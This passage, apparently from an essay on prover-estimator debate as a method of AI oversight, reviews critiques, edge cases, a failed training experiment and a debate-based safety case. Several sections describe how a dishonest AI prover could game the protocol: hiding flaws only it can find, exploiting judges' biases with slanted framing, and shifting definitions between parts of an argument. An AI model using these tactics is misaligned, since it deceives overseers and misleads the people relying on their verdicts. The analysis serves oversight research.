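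The corrected definition covers every joint distribution and measures each part by its overall probability. It therefore allows for errors that occur together, and ρ is at least 1 for any claim that its parts could overturn. In the corrected proof, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ per round and the honest prover's guarantee is 1/ρ^(d+1). The earlier theorem gave a guarantee of about 1/n for a question of length n, regardless of depth. The correction weakens the guarantee for deep trees but covers arguments that the old definition excluded, such as a short proof in which every step has to be right.

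### Does this solve the original problem?

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with her comment.

When Pfau asked why she thought so, Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, since anyone could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look just like the obfuscated ones.

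Both ways of splitting the question about N support her. When N is prime, the prover knows the right answer for every range, but the conclusion that N is prime depends on all 1,024 answers, so the split is unstable. When N is composite, the conclusion depends on the one range that contains a factor, which the prover can't identify. The split into ranges therefore fails one condition or the other in both cases.

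The split into about 2,000 squarings works better because the prover can answer every part, but a mistake in any one squaring can make the final result wrong. If the prover splits the calculation into halves until single squarings are left, ρ is 2 and there are eleven levels, so an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/2¹², or 1/4,096, even though the argument is sound, easy for a model and takes little work to check in full.

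Barnes describes the requirement as a combination of stability and compactness. An argument can be less stable if it is shorter, and the important factor is how quickly the debate yields evidence about which side is dishonest. The quantity 1/ρ^(d+1) expresses this trade-off. Irving adds a third requirement, that the prover knows the answers to the parts. Without it, mathematicians could rewrite almost any problem so that it has plenty of independent evidence but consists of parts that nobody can answer.

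So the practical value depends on how often true conclusions have short, stable arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her physics experiments may have argued badly, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she finds it easy to think of exceptions, such as Christiano's example of a model that learns a language without seeing any translations. It may interpret a sentence correctly from patterns across a huge amount of text, without having a compact argument that a person could follow.

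She also hopes for a protocol that checks whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. They would know for a proof about a primality test, but not for the ranges. Such a protocol could accept long, fragile arguments like the proof. It would still miss anything a model knows but can't support with an argument that people understand.

The 2025 result gives a precise condition under which honest arguments win, so it is more than a decision to ignore suspicious arguments. But Barnes's assessment seems right, because the condition excludes much of what made the original problem hard. Nobody has measured how many real questions meet the condition.

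### When the prover knows more than the estimator

One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two are supposed to have the same knowledge, for example because they are copies of one model. In the theorem, the estimator can call the prover at every step of its calculation.

In the network example, suppose the prover secretly knows that machine 517 is compromised but claims that the network is secure. The estimator spreads its doubt over all 1,024 machines. The prover then picks machine 517 and says that the estimator's probability is too high. The person finds the intruder, and the prover receives a reward of 1,023/1,024. An honest answer would have brought only the small opening reward. The rules would therefore reward a prover for making false claims with flaws that only it can find.

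If the estimator can query a copy of the prover to identify the compromised machine, it gives machine 517 a probability close to 0 of being clean, and the prover earns almost nothing. Irving thinks a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see its reasoning or its context. He expects this to fail if the prover is much stronger than the other model or very different from it. Developers would therefore have to show that the estimator has the same knowledge as the prover, which could be difficult if training gives the two models different skills.

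### When people misjudge the last claim

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges who share a bias, such as a bias towards pleasant claims. The prover writes the parts and chooses which one goes to the person, so it can exploit such a bias. It might describe the same result as "87% of patients had no side effects" or "13% of patients had side effects", depending on which verdict it is arguing for.

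An estimator that tries to predict the biased verdict may be unable to stay consistent, because people's judgements can contradict one another. If a person would accept each part but reject the conclusion that follows from those parts, the estimator can't match every judgement without contradicting itself. The prover can then earn points either from the person's verdict or from the contradiction between rounds.

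Irving accepted that this is a serious problem, since such a bias can spoil even the full tree. Some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias, but this one is not claimed to. He was particularly worried about organisations that plan to use such methods for AI safety research, because people like to believe a new safety scheme will work.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full attempt to train language models with this kind of debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages from a reading benchmark. The prover and the estimator both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and larger AI models replaced the human judge.

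Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward remained mostly negative, and it still behaved much like the original model. Results were just as erratic with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The largest run took four days for 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

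Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't reliably produce a signal that models can learn from by gradual adjustment, and that small scale isn't the only reason for the failure. Their experiment doesn't establish the second point. The prover barely changed from its starting point, so the experiment didn't test which strategies the rules reward. The debates were also shallow, and the models were small by 2026 standards. In addition, they trained the estimator on correct labels for many of the parts, whereas the theory relies only on a verdict about the last claim.

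The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscation. Before testing it, they recommend checking that the judge's labels are reliable, that the prover can produce coherent splits, and that the estimator can give reasonable probabilities without an opponent. The experiment is better evidence about these practical obstacles than about the theorem.

### What depends on it

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how much might depend on this step. It outlines how a developer could argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't cause serious harm. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks.

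The argument has four main claims. Training has taught the models to play the debate game well, good play means the agent is rarely wrong, continued training keeps errors rare while the agent is in use, and a few errors can't do unacceptable damage. The second claim depends on prover-estimator debate. The developer would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full tree would, and then show that those answers are mostly true.

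The word "nearly" makes stability necessary, because a small disturbance in the probabilities must not change the outcome. The sketch leaves a blank where the evidence for this should go. It also appeared before the protocol did, so it relied on a theorem that was not yet public and whose first version turned out to contain an error. The outline doesn't depend on this particular protocol, which could be replaced by a better one.

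The sketch also points out that a prover could define a term differently in different parts of an argument, as the dishonest debaters did with "the iceberg" in the physics experiments. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate has nothing comparable. Until someone combines the two, an argument could win because each part is true under its own definitions, even if those definitions are inconsistent with each other.

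According to the sketch, the protocol is expected to return no answer to questions without a stable argument. That would be acceptable for safety, but if it happened often, the agent would be of little use. Research plans frequently depend on a judgement about what is likely to work, which is hard to break into independent pieces of evidence.

### Probabilities in an amplification step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments are also a problem in amplification, but they don't apply their protocol there, so extending the idea to amplification is an inference.

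A person could ask the model for a joint distribution over the 1,024 ranges instead of a separate answer for each. If the distribution gave a 100% chance that exactly one range contains a factor, the person would record a 0% chance that N is prime, as with the chain of conditional probabilities. The person could then pass that probability up the tree, and developers could train the next model on it.

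But this only works if the model gives the right joint distribution. If it treats the ranges as independent, which it might, the assembled probability would be 37%. In prover-estimator debate, an estimator that first gave "N is prime" a probability of 0% and then implied 37% would lose points to any prover that had said the first figure was too low. An amplification step doesn't reward anyone for noticing the difference. Developers could compare the two figures automatically, but the comparison would miss the error if the model's estimates were wrong but consistent with each other.

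In debate, the person's verdict on the last claim keeps the estimator from settling on probabilities that are consistent but false, and the prover has a reason to choose the claim whose probability is furthest from the truth. Developers could turn amplification into a version of prover-estimator debate by adding a second model, with a person still splitting the question. The second model would look for the part with the least accurate probability and earn points when a person's eventual verdict proved it right.

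The limit on a dishonest prover's reward should still apply, because the theorem allows any split, including an obfuscated one. But a person who can think only of ranges would still provide a split for which the theorem guarantees nothing useful to an honest prover.

In debate, developers keep the prover's answer, and the theorem limits what the prover can gain by being wrong. In this version of amplification, they would instead train the next model on the estimator's probabilities. The theorem guarantees only that this particular prover can't gain from the errors in those probabilities. A later model with more knowledge might gain from them, so developers would have to retrain the estimator each time the model improved.
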